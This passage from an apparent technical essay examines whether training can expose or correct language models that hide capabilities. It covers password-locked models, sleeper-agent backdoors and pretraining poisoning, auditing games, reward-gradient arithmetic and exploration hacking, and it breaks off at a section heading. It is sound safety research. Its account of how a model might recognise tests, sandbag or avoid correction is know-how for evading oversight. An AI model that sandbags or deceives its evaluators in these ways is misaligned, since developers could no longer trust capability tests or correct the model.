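Pretraining rewards a model for working out who wrote a text, even though no training text calls for it, just as it led the chess model described earlier to estimate players' ratings. In one of the cases reported by users of GPT-4's base model, a programmer gave it two draft paragraphs of a blog post, and after about two rounds it produced a link to her drafts that included her name. These reports are anecdotal, and nobody knows how often the model guessed wrongly.

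In this example, the model's guess about the author slightly changes the probabilities of many later words, and training scores every one of them, so the model isn't concealing anything from the loss. But a tester who reads the output may see only a fluent paragraph. Standard tests set specified tasks, usually for a model trained to act as an assistant, and assistants often avoid guessing about the person they are talking to. A better test would give a base model a passage and compare the probabilities it assigns to the real author's name and to other plausible names.

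This failure comes from the choice of test, so a low pretraining loss does not protect against it, and it could still matter for safety. Redwood Research imagines a model that recognises the owner of an anonymous account from the writing style and uses this to convince another AI system that it is not in a test. A human tester in a hurry would probably not identify the owner.

### What demonstrations can reveal

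If a tester suspects a latent ability, the natural next step is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. According to Redwood Research, given enough demonstrations on roughly the same kind of task as the test, this brings performance up to at least the level of the demonstrations or the level at which the model can imitate them, whichever is lower.

Suppose the demonstrations are chess games by players rated 2500. If the model could imitate players rated up to 2800, fine-tuning would bring it to about 2500, and the tester would learn only that it can play at least that well. If the model reached only 2000, the tester would conclude that it probably couldn't play at 2500 before fine-tuning either.

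Fabien Roger, who worked on the password-locked models, has pointed out a weakness in the second conclusion. A model may succeed by methods that no human would demonstrate. For example, a model that fails to break into a computer by copying human experts might manage it by dividing up the task or reasoning differently. It would then be worse at imitating the demonstrations than at doing the task. Redwood gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, where AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did, so training them to work like people might make them worse at the tasks.

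Copying the visible signs of a model's own best method doesn't necessarily help either. Zhang and colleagues studied a reward-trained model that wrote "Wait" about six times per answer, often to begin a check. When they inserted the word into the base model's answers by a fixed rule, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%.

Pretraining has the same ceiling, because its text consists of demonstrations, most of them by people. If a model's best way of solving a problem appears in no document, the loss never penalises the model for not using it. Demonstrations from a stronger model can raise the ceiling. Yue and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts per problem they tested, though the fine-tuning may have taught it new methods.

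## Can concealment survive in contexts that training does not cover?

A model might use its knowledge of chemistry wherever it helps predict the training text, but still withhold that knowledge in a situation the text never contains, such as a safety test several years later.

### Two models with the same loss

Suppose no training document contains a page headed "March 2031". Two models make identical predictions on every other page, but after that heading, one answers chemistry questions correctly and the other gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.95. Both models have exactly the same training loss because they differ only on text that training never includes. A developer who compared their loss curves, or tested them on fresh text from the same sources, would see no difference.

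Further training on the same text wouldn't necessarily make the two models converge. The second model's wrong answers may come from a component that stays inactive until it detects the heading, like the Roman-numeral suppressor described earlier. In that case, only weight decay would act on the component.

Whether training produces the first or the second model therefore depends on how networks generalise. Generalisation favours the first, because the weights used to answer chemistry questions under other headings will normally produce answers under this one too. The loss doesn't penalise the second model, but it doesn't push the weights towards it either.

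### What selective concealment would need

A model that conceals capabilities only in some contexts must be able to recognise those contexts, and something must have caused it to withhold answers in them.

Recognising a context that training does not cover is probably the easier part of concealment. To predict text well, a model already has to distinguish an exam paper from a forum post and estimate when a page was written. It could also use its own writing as a cue. Redwood Research points out that long outputs a model generates itself always fall outside the distribution of its training demonstrations. A model usually computes its likely next tokens partway through its layers, so it may detect when a passage contains tokens it would almost never have produced.

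This cue could be faint for a base model. If the model's probabilities exactly matched those of the training text, its samples would be statistically indistinguishable from that text. A model that could detect how human writing differs from its own could also use those differences to predict human writing better, so training to reduce the loss tends to remove them. But developers often make a model choose its likeliest tokens more often than people would. Suppose a passage contains 50 places where the likelier of two tokens has a probability of 0.9. People would choose the likelier token all 50 times in only 0.5% of such passages, whereas a model that always picks the likelier token would do so in all of them.

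The loss doesn't penalise the second model for withholding answers after the March 2031 heading, but it doesn't reward this either, so something else would have to cause the withholding. Someone may have put text into the training data that pairs a certain context with bad answers. The model may be predicting a fictional AI that fails its tests, as discussed earlier, or later training may have taught it to underperform. The model may also misapply a rule that it learned for another purpose. For instance, if strangely formatted pages in the training text are mostly spam, the model may give spam-like answers when testing software uses a format that wasn't in that text. This last cause seems the most likely in a base model that nobody has tampered with, and the concealment would then be accidental.

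A broad body of training text leaves less room for any of this, because it includes many test questions with their answers. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a published test question. A run of 10 trillion tokens then contains a billion such answers. If a component that suppresses answers in real tests also fires on 1% of the published ones, training corrects it 10 million times, as many as in the 90/10 example, where the consistent push outweighed the noise. By the same crude estimate, noise could outweigh the push only if the component fired on fewer than about 0.4% of the published answers.

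Concealment can survive more easily where published tests differ from the ones used to evaluate the model. Developers often remove test questions from the training text so that a model can't score well by memorising the answers, and they may also remove dangerous material. Both practices remove some of the text that would have trained a model not to conceal its capabilities. Related questions usually remain, however, and a model that withholds answers only to the exact questions on an unpublished test would need a way to identify them.

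### Backdoors and poisoned text

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger. Research on backdoors shows that a model can follow such a rule and still perform normally on inputs without the trigger.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known example. It describes models trained to behave harmfully when a trigger was present and normally otherwise, which then went through standard safety training. This included reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, supervised fine-tuning on examples of such behaviour, and penalties for misbehaving on inputs found by an automated search. None of these methods removed the harmful behaviour. If safety examples don't contain the trigger, their loss doesn't depend directly on how the model responds to it, so the harmful response can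 persist.

A replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found that whether a backdoor survives further training depends heavily on the details. The researchers trained five Llama models, with 8 or 70 billion weights, to repeat a hostile phrase in response to the trigger. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from only one of the five. Fine-tuning on pirate-style answers that didn't include the trigger removed it, or nearly did, from four. The fifth, an 8-billion-weight model, resisted both treatments even when the researchers adjusted all of its weights in unusually large steps.

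The pirate training probably worked because talking like a pirate carried over to prompts with the trigger and replaced the hostile phrase. It seems to have only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs that used ordinary helpful answers, the backdoor behaviour disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could neither explain nor predict this. Training in one context can therefore change behaviour in a context it never covers, but the change may be temporary.

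The replication also differs from *Sleeper Agents* on what makes a backdoor persist. One variant of the training produced more persistent backdoors in the original but less persistent ones in the replication. The replicators claim only that the original developers hadn't tried every treatment that might have removed the backdoor, not that the original result was wrong. Their models differed in several ways from the original ones, which were versions of Anthropic's Claude.

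Those backdoors came from training after pretraining. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied backdoors introduced during pretraining itself. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and mixed in documents that taught a backdoor. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text, but they found that the number of documents needed stayed nearly constant. The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share of poisoned text needed must have shrunk by roughly the same factor.

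Forty times as much clean text thus failed to dilute the backdoor. We would expect this if the clean text never contained the trigger, since training on it would then do little to weaken the response. The result is compatible with Gu and colleagues' finding that small models don't learn facts that make up too small a share of their training text, because the biographies they used contained many separate facts, while poisoned documents can all teach the same simple rule. That rule needs little capacity, and every document strengthens the same mechanism.

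In both cases the training data taught the condition. Wherever the trigger occurred, the recorded text continued with the planted behaviour, so the prediction loss favoured that behaviour. The results are consistent with the weak form of the argument, that pretraining doesn't reward concealment on the text it scores, because the models were predicting their text accurately. The studies also don't show that such conditions arise without being planted. But they do show that a model with a low average loss and normal behaviour on ordinary prompts can still behave very differently in a rare context, so a tester can't rely on those two signs to rule this out.

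### Correcting concealment with demonstrations

If a developer finds the context in which a model conceals an ability, and has some correct answers for it, the prediction loss can penalise the concealment directly. Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well this works on the password-locked models described at the start. The table shows how many good demonstrations they needed to recover the hidden performance of models with about 7 billion weights.

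| Task | Demonstrations needed to recover most of the hidden performance | Final performance |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | often one | close to the level with the password |
| Competition mathematics | often one | close to the level with the password |
| Explaining a mistake in code | a few | well below the level with the password |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | a few hundred | close to the level with the password |

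On all the tasks except multiple choice, 512 demonstrations weren't much better than four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple choice needs more because each example is less informative and easier to memorise. A demonstration in code may supply hundreds of scored tokens, all showing the model that this context calls for competent work, whereas a choice among four letters supplies one token and at most two bits of information. The density of the training signal seems to matter in fine-tuning as it does in pretraining.

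The shortfall in explaining mistakes came from the demonstrations, so it is weak evidence of how firmly the ability was hidden. Before locking that model, the researchers had used reward-based training to improve its explanations beyond what fine-tuning on the reference explanations could match. When they used demonstrations from the improved model instead, performance came very close to the password level.

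Poor demonstrations worked less well, no matter how many the researchers used. With answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below what they could do with the password. We would expect this from the demonstration ceiling described earlier. More surprisingly, performance on two of the four tasks improved slightly with demonstrations from the very weak models that the locked models had learned to imitate.

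The correction also spread to areas that the fine-tuning did not cover. The researchers fine-tuned on 512 demonstrations from a single area, such as one branch of mathematics, and measured performance across all the locked areas. Performance usually rose as much as it did after fine-tuning on demonstrations from every area, though the spread varied by subject on the multiple-choice questions. Demonstrations in mathematics could also unlock code, and vice versa. This held even when each area had its own password. However, separate passwords also made the locks weaker, as these models did better without the password and worse with it than models with a single password.

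Demonstrations from a subject left out of the locking data were not very effective at unlocking the models. The lock had also spread to such subjects, so the models underperformed there without being directly trained to. Concealment, like its correction, can therefore generalise to subjects that training did not cover.

Most of these models learned their concealment after pretraining, and fine-tuning often makes shallow changes that are easy to undo. To check whether this explained the results, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny transformers, with 18 million weights, to apply chains of simple functions to four numbers. Some models learned the functions first and the password lock later, while others saw locked examples from the start, in which half the functions did nothing unless the password was present. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations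 to reach the same performance, but a small number was still enough to unlock them. This is the closest of these experiments to concealment that forms in pretraining, though a tiny model trained on a toy task is very different from a large language model.

### The Elicitation Game and later tests

*The Elicitation Game* compared fine-tuning with two other ways to reveal hidden abilities: prompting and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity during use, as Karvonen did with his chess model. It tested an ordinary password-locked model and introduced another based on circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts the internal activity behind particular outputs. According to the 2024 workshop version, prompting and steering both revealed the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions but not in code generation, where the circuit-broken model was especially resistant. Combining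 methods improved the results.

A later version reached a different conclusion about steering. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), that version found that prompting and fine-tuning could reveal hidden abilities but steering could not, and it recommended fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting* disputes the finding on steering. A more targeted form of steering matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and also revealed hidden coding ability in three models specialised for code. In many of these models, the lock was evidently confined to a small part of the internal activity at the point where the model decides its answer. That fits the small number of demonstrations Greenblatt and colleagues needed, because a gradient step has little to change if one small mechanism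 hides the ability.

The same paper examined models from three families that had learned through reinforcement learning to sandbag in certain contexts, arguably a more natural route than imitating a weaker model. The lock had a similar form, and steering recovered about 95% to 101% of the hidden performance. These results suggest that locks may look alike even when they arise in different ways. But the researchers still chose the contexts and rewarded the underperformance.

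*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also finds a localised mechanism. Intervening on certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that read from earlier tokens, revealed hidden abilities with little effect on the accuracy of honest answers. The paper still treats fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations as a strong baseline.

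### Where a correction stops

The auditing games by Taylor and colleagues show that a correction in one context may not spread to others. The team that built the two sandbagging models made Cedar underperform on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking challenges that required using software tools to find a hidden piece of text. Both imitated a weaker model so closely that prompting was a poor way to reveal their capabilities.

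The other team could fine-tune each model on one successful answer from a stronger model. The table shows how much this changed accuracy, in percentage points. The results for Oak on hacking challenges come from analysis after the game, because the team ran out of time to train on those tasks during it.

| Model | Demonstration | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Science question | Hacking challenges | +17 |
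| Cedar | Science question | Tic-tac-toe | +41 |
| Oak | Hacking challenge | Hacking challenges | +35 |
| Oak | Reasoning question | Reasoning questions | +7 |
| Oak | Reasoning question | Hacking challenges | 0 |

A demonstration on almost any task improved Cedar's performance on the others, although tic-tac-toe was an exception. For Oak, only a demonstration of the concealed task removed the concealment. The formula for how a gradient step on one context affects another explains the difference. Cedar was concealing its ability on the science question, so the loss there penalised the mechanism that also hid its other abilities. Oak was concealing nothing on the reasoning question, so the loss there did not penalise concealment, and the gradient step left its concealment on hacking challenges unchanged.

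Oak's result need not conflict with the spread that Greenblatt and colleagues found. Their models concealed something in every area the demonstrations came from, so the lock was active on each demonstration. Correction seems to depend on the model concealing something on the training examples, through a mechanism it also uses on the test.

More general training didn't reveal Oak's or Cedar's hidden abilities. The auditors trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, a method that had revealed hidden abilities in earlier studies. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tests went down. Taylor and colleagues note that the earlier studies often used examples much closer to the tests.

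Even the successful corrections are hard to interpret. Oak gained about 35 points from a single demonstration of a hacking challenge, but only 13 from its password. The demonstration either taught Oak something new or brought out an ability that the password hadn't, so the gain doesn't measure how much Oak was sandbagging. Improvement that spreads to other kinds of tasks isn't a reliable sign of sandbagging either, since a model that wasn't sandbagging gained 10 points on reasoning questions after one programming demonstration.

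Redwood Research describes a trade-off for any model that sandbags. If it underperforms on many tasks, ordinary training is more likely to correct it by accident. If it underperforms on only a few, training is less likely to correct it, but its scores may look odd, since models usually do better on easier problems than on harder ones of the same kind. Odd scores are harder to notice when nobody knows what scores to expect, for example on a test of whether the model can manipulate its own internal activity.

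### Can developers supply the right examples?

Demonstrations written by experts are expensive, so a developer may have only a few. In Redwood's example, ten dangerous tasks are divided at random, five for training and five for testing. If a model sandbags on only one of them, such as colluding with other AI systems, that task has an even chance of falling in the test set. Fine-tuning on the five training tasks may then leave the concealment in place. The standard assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution doesn't help much with so few examples.

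The problem gets worse when concealment is rare. If a model sandbags on one task in a thousand and the developer demonstrates 100 tasks chosen at random, there is about a 90% chance that the sample includes none of the sandbagged tasks. Even if it includes one, that task may have little effect on the total loss. Missing rare concealment could be acceptable in a test of average performance, but not in a test of whether the model can do any one of many dangerous things.

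Fine-tuning trains a model to continue demonstrations, which are usually written by people or other models. The model could learn to do this well and still underperform when it recognises that it wrote the earlier part of an answer itself, because the loss would not be computed in that context. Redwood suggests inserting human-written passages into the model's own answers at irregular points, so that it can't tell which kind of text comes next. Developers could also watch for a growing gap between how well a model predicts good answers and how well it writes them, but a gap alone wouldn't show sandbagging, because small errors can also accumulate over a long answer.

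Taylor and colleagues raise a related concern about models that know when they are in training. Such a model could take easily checked answers as a sign of training, perform well on those tasks, and continue to sandbag on others. The loss would then not penalise the sandbagging, because the model would not sandbag during training.

### Are the test models too easy to correct?

In all the successful corrections above, researchers had made the models conceal something, and this may have made the concealment fragile. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that they had trained their models to do well when the password was present. This might have made the good behaviour unusually easy to elicit, whereas an ability hidden for other reasons could be less prominent and depend on the context in more complicated ways.

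Researchers trained a reasoning model with 32 billion weights to submit wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems. They built several versions, varying the proportion of training examples in which a password unlocked correct answers. The smaller that proportion was, the harder it was to recover close to full performance. The researchers' best guess is that the password examples keep the good behaviour salient to the model. Experimenters can use a password to prove that a model still has an ability, but training the model with one may also make that ability easier to recover.

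Fine-tuning may also remove planted behaviour by accident. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that methods which use fine-tuning to expose deception can appear to succeed when they have only erased it. In the pirate experiments, training on answers in an irrelevant style disrupted most of the backdoors. If almost any training breaks a planted rule, the success of correct demonstrations is weaker evidence about the prediction loss than it seems. In Oak's case, though, demonstrations of other tasks left the concealment intact while one demonstration of the concealed task removed it, so at least some corrections depend on the right context.

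Concealment that arises from reasoning could be harder or easier to remove. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly, which may have given the models a habit of underperforming without an understanding of why. A model that reasons about its situation might adapt when someone tries to correct it. But it would also have to decide when and how to underperform, and auditors might be able to detect that reasoning.

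Redwood argues that training on the prediction loss should work on such a model too. To sandbag, the model must take a step such as concluding that it is being tested and should do badly. If removing that step would lower the loss, gradient descent will probably remove it, and a change as simple as "don't do badly on purpose" should need few examples. A test and real use may also differ by only a few cues, so a small change to the weights might make the model treat one like the other. The argument applies to many causes of underperformance. *Reference-Grafting* gives it modest support, having found similar locks in differently trained models. However, the argument assumes that training applies the loss in the context where the model sandbags, and that the model isn't gradient hacking.

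### Habits that might prevent sandbagging

Some alignment researchers argue, more optimistically, that a model with a hidden long-term goal might still perform well in contexts that training doesn't cover, even if it would benefit from sandbagging and faced no countermeasures. During training, the model will have developed many habits that work without explicit reasoning about its goal and sometimes override such reasoning. Training shapes these overrides so that they happen at the right times in the contexts it covers. A real opportunity to sandbag lies outside those contexts, so the model's behaviour there depends on how its habits generalise. Training penalised underperformance in the most similar contexts, so the habit of performing well may override reasoning that favours sandbagging.

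The argument fits pretraining well, since a base model is trained to use its knowledge to predict trillions of tokens. If a user asks about a chemical reaction that appeared in hundreds of textbooks in the training data, the model will probably produce the answer through the same computation it used in training. To withhold the answer, it would have to interrupt that computation in a context where it was never trained to do so.

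The argument is weaker for harder tasks. A long research project requires deliberate planning at many points, and a model that plans can also reason about whether to do well. Unexpected capability on these tasks would often worry people most. One critic adds that a model that has repeatedly acted against its goals out of habit would want to get rid of those habits. But to do so, it would have to influence its own training, or notice and resist the habit each time.

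The habit argument also depends on what the model has practised. Cedar's builders trained it to underperform on school mathematics, conversations and web text, and this habit of concealment spread to science questions and hacking challenges that its training hadn't included. Ordinary pretraining gives a model much more practice in using its knowledge than in withholding it. That habit gives us more reason to trust a base model's answers to factual questions about biology than to trust its performance on a month of independent research.

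## What changes when the training signal is a sparse reward?

Often nobody can demonstrate how to do a month of original research or break into a well-defended computer, so developers can't train a model on demonstrations of these tasks. But people can still check whether a model has done them, and reinforcement learning requires only that check. However, reinforcement learning corrects concealment very unevenly, and hardly at all when the concealment is nearly complete.

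### How reward training works

Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model writes itself, as described at the start. The model usually writes several answers to each prompt, drawing every token at random from its own probabilities. In REINFORCE, the basic method behind most current ones, an answer y to a prompt x moves the weights in the direction

R(y) Σₜ ∇ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where R(y) is the answer's score, or reward. The sum is the step that the prediction loss would take if y were recorded text. In effect, REINFORCE treats the model's own answer as a demonstration and weights it by its score. All the tokens of a correct answer get the same weight, including those in any false starts. A wrong answer with a reward of zero has no effect.

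### Two gradients for one choice

Suppose the test on the unknown salt is now conclusive, so that A is always the right answer, and the model gives A a probability of p. We saw earlier that the prediction loss's gradient with respect to A's logit is p − q, where q is how often the text gives A. Here q = 1, so training pushes the logit up in proportion to 1 − p.

Now suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 for A and zero for anything else. The expected reward is p, and differentiating the softmax function gives an upward push of

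∂p/∂z(A) = p(1 − p).

The extra factor of p is the chance that the model samples A. If it samples A, the push is 1 − p, as strong as under the prediction loss, but if it samples another answer, there is no push.

| Probability of the right answer | Push from the prediction loss | Average push from the reward | Chance of at least one right answer in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | over 99.9% |
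| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000999 | 6.2% |
| 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 0.0064% |

At p = 0.001, the prediction loss corrects concealment almost as strongly as it can, while the average correction from the reward is a thousand times weaker. If there are two possible answers and training adjusts their logits directly with a step size of 0.1, raising p from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 40 steps with the prediction loss and about 5,000 with the reward. Starting from one in a million, it takes about 75 steps with the prediction loss and about 5 million with the reward.

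The same factor appears when p is the probability that a whole answer is correct, because ∇ ln p = ∇p / p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expands the logarithm as

ln p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

and points out that maximising expected reward keeps only the first term. This is a good approximation when the model nearly always succeeds and a very poor one when it nearly always fails. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves a related result for any model whose gradients stay within a fixed bound. As the model becomes certain of any one outcome, including error, the reward gradient shrinks to zero. Reward training therefore has almost as little effect on a model that always fails as on one that always succeeds.

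### When every attempt fails

These pushes are averages, which a real training run has to estimate by sampling attempts. With groups of 64 attempts, only about one group in 16 contains a right answer when p = 0.001, and about one in 15,600 when p is one in a million.

Many current methods score each answer relative to the others in its group. The widely used GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, the mean is 0.016 and the standard deviation is 0.124. The successful answer then gets a weight of about 7.9 and each failed one about −0.13, so a rare success has a large effect. But if all 64 fail, every reward equals the mean and every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group, whether it failed through ignorance, bad luck or deliberate underperformance.

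*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes averaging over only the successful answers, which brings the reward gradient closer to that of ln p. The paper's formulas imply that the expected gradient equals that of ln p multiplied by the chance that a group of attempts contains at least one success. With 64 attempts and p = 0.001, this multiplier is 0.062, which makes the gradient about 60 times stronger than the ordinary reward gives. At p = one in a million, the multiplier is only 0.000064. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, try to reduce this remaining bias against hard prompts by dividing a fixed number of attempts unevenly among prompts. But at one in a million, a developer would still need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing one success.

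Mild concealment can also make success this rare in a long task, because small errors accumulate as they do in long worked solutions. If a model could give the correct step a probability of 0.99 at each of 100 steps, it would succeed 37% of the time. If it gives each correct step 0.9 instead, it succeeds 0.0027% of the time, and a group of 64 attempts has a 0.17% chance of containing a success. On a recorded solution, the same concealment would raise the total prediction loss by 9.5 nats.

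### How much information does a reward carry?

The two signals can also be compared in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that, for most of pretraining, a model gets about 3 bits from each token of text. A pass-or-fail grade gives at most one bit for a whole answer. Reasoning models at the time produced answers of more than 10,000 tokens, and answers could exceed a million tokens on long tasks that involve using software. Even a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, according to *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026), whereas 1,024 tokens of written feedback could in theory carry about 17,600.

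Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies the same calculation to a whole training run. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on 5.3 million sampled answers, so the rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, one per answer. At 3 bits per token, fewer than 2 million tokens of ordinary text would carry as much information. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens.

A pass/fail grade carries one bit only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 0.001, it carries 0.011 bits on average, while the right answer would carry about 10 bits. One critic objects that this comparison is inconsistent. If there are only two possible answers, a grade that rejects one identifies the other, so the grade is as informative as the recorded answer.

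The objection is correct, but it also shows that counting bits can overstate what reward training learns. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.001 and B is the only alternative. The grader will reject almost every answer, and each rejection implies that A is right. REINFORCE hardly uses this information. Even with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, it raises A's logit by only about 0.002 on average.

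A different objection is that the bits in a reward are unusually useful. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, points out that reward training can produce large gains in as few as ten steps, and that it outperforms repeated fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers, even though fine-tuning scores every token. The essay attributes this to the reward measuring only success, whereas most bits in text have nothing to do with the task. Oxford AIGI partly agrees, saying that the exact wording of a hasty online comment has little value and that its own figures are upper limits on what a model could learn.

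*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) provides evidence for the objection. Morris and colleagues trained only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, in a model with 7 billion weights. Rewarded for correct answers, the model scored 91% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 83% after supervised fine-tuning of the same number of parameters. The starting score is unclear, since the paper gives 76% in one place and 88% in another. When they trained on harder problems, the average over six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all the weights gave 55.2%. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning makes the model learn irrelevant details of the demonstrations, while comparing many scored attempts makes the features that lead to success stand out.

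If 26 bytes can bring out this much ability, a concealed ability probably wouldn't stay hidden for lack of information. A model that already has the ability may need only a small change, which a few rewarded successes could produce. But the models in these experiments succeeded often from the start. According to the essay, too, reward training works only after earlier training has raised the success rate to a reasonable level. A model that conceals an ability well enough never reaches that level, even though the change it needs may be tiny.

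### Exploration hacking

In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger considers tests in which developers first train a model on the task they want to measure. In his example, the task is to start up rented cloud computers and use them to train other models. A model capable of this could hide the ability by deliberately failing every attempt during training. Reinforcement learning would then have no success to reward, so the score would stay low and the developers would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't do the task. Hubinger calls this exploration hacking.

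Supervised fine-tuning isn't vulnerable to exploration hacking, because the model has no influence over the demonstrations. A model could resist fine-tuning only by gradient hacking, which is probably far harder. To hack exploration, it only has to know what success looks like and avoid it.

But the model has to conceal the capability extremely consistently. If it succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, a run as long as R1-Zero's would contain about 530 successes, assuming that every attempt was at the concealed task. In practice there would be more, because each rewarded success makes the next more likely. To have an even chance of finishing the run without any successes, the model would have to succeed less than once in about 7.6 million attempts. Concealment is much easier in shorter tests. If a developer makes only 1,000 attempts, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 has a 90% chance of never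 succeeding.

A model can also fail to explore by accident. If it never tries the method that would work, perhaps because people rarely use it, the rewards will be just as uninformative. We therefore can't tell from a flat training curve whether a model is sandbagging, unintentionally failing to use an ability it has, or unable to do the task.

### Can a model sandbag on a task that people can check?

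Suppose a computer will display a blue banana only if someone breaks into it. Its owner doesn't know how to break in but can easily see whether the banana has appeared. If a model could break in but would hate to, could the owner train it to make the banana appear?

Under one hypothesis in the debate over sandbagging, if a model can do a task and people can check whether it has succeeded, its owner can probably get it to do the task with existing training methods. The hypothesis allows for rare exceptions and excludes models far beyond human ability. A weaker version covers only tasks that people can already perform, which is a smaller set because people can recognise many successes they couldn't produce. This version is easier to defend because people can demonstrate such tasks, and the prediction loss can then correct the model directly.

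If the full hypothesis is true, developers could trust a much wider range of capability tests. They could also get a model that opposed their aims to do useful work, such as finding security flaws or looking for evidence of its own misbehaviour. The model's help might let them check more tasks, which would extend the hypothesis to those tasks.

The main argument for the hypothesis is that the model already has the ability, so training only has to bring it out, and checking the model's output shows which behaviour to reinforce. Supporters compare the model to a spy who works on an enemy weapons project and contributes just enough to keep the job. Unlike the spy, whose brain nobody adjusts when they help slightly more than they meant to, the model has its weights adjusted whenever it gets a reward. These adjustments may be hard for a misaligned model to resist.

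The main argument against relying on a sparse reward is the exploration problem. If the model fails on purpose in every attempt to break in, the owner has no success to reward. The owner can't write a demonstration either, because nobody knows what a successful break-in would look like.

Supporters answer that sandbagging would be risky for the model, because it may not know which tasks people can demonstrate. If it fails at a task they can demonstrate, they may fine-tune it on demonstrations and change the goals it was sandbagging to protect. Hubinger suggests exploiting this uncertainty by fine-tuning the model on weak human examples and then using reinforcement learning to look for stronger performance. A model that can't tell which cases people can demonstrate won't know when exploration hacking is safe.

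A model can sometimes tell when developers couldn't detect a deliberate failure. In Hubinger's example, developers ask a deceptive model to examine its own internal workings for signs of deception. They may have demonstrations from other deceptive models. But if the model sees that its own deception resembles the deception in those models, it can infer that people don't know how to find that kind, since otherwise they would have caught it already. It could then fail the task without much risk.

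The reply about risk also changes what the hypothesis relies on. If a model cooperates because a demonstration might exist, its caution, rather than the reward, prevents the sandbagging. The developer then has to guess how the model weighs that risk, which makes the exceptions harder to identify in advance. Successful gradient hacking would undermine even the weaker version of the hypothesis, since demonstrations would no longer work.

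I think the gradient comparison strongly supports the weaker version of the hypothesis but supports the full version much less. A demonstration corrects a model most when the model gives the right answer almost no chance, whereas a reward works well only if the model sometimes succeeds. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to underperform selectively can resist reward training meant to bring out the hidden ability. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, which lets developers use any available method, but it does mean that rewards alone may not reveal an ability even when the task can be checked.

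### When the reward favours doing worse

So far the grader has rewarded the right answer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes the reward that developers really want from the proxy that training uses in its place. Even in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers, the reward is still a proxy. If the grader gives a for the right answer and b for the wrong one, the average push on the right answer's logit is

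p(1 − p)(a − b).

When b is larger than a, training lowers the probability of the right answer. This could happen if an answer key contains a mistake, or if human graders prefer a familiar wrong answer to a right one they don't recognise. The prediction loss similarly favoured the pupils' misconception on the homework forum, but the best prediction there still gave the right gas a probability equal to how often pupils named it. A reward that consistently favours the wrong answer keeps lowering the right answer's probability until the model almost never gives it.

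A model can also earn more reward by not trying. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* considers training that gives 1 for success, a smaller reward c for a fallback, such as an admission that the model can't solve the problem, and nothing for an error. Suppose c is 0.3 and the model would succeed in 25% of its attempts. It earns an average of 0.25 by trying and 0.3 by always using the fallback, so training favours the fallback. The paper proves that the gradient then fades as the fallback becomes certain. If other training later raised the model's chance of success to 60%, the model might keep using the fallback and conceal the improvement. Developers may have good reasons to reward honest admissions of failure, but a tester who sees only the fallback would underestimate what the model can do.

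Training could reward deliberate underperformance if a score affects what happens later in the same episode. Suppose a model takes a placement test and then gets ten tasks, with one point for passing the test and one for each task it solves. If it passes, it gets hard tasks and solves three; if it fails, it gets easy ones and solves nine. Passing earns 4 points in total and failing earns 9, so training rewards failing the test on purpose. This can't happen in pretraining, because the model's predictions don't affect which text comes next.

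Standard methods credit an answer only with rewards from its own episode. If a low score brings a benefit months later, such as less strict oversight, that benefit isn't counted in the reward, so training can't directly reinforce scoring low to get it. To score low for that reason, the model would need to have acquired a longer-term goal in some other way. It might also score low on a safety test out of habit, if it learned to do so in similar-looking episodes like the placement test. Developers could therefore check whether a poor score makes later tasks easier in any of their training environments.

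### What testers have found

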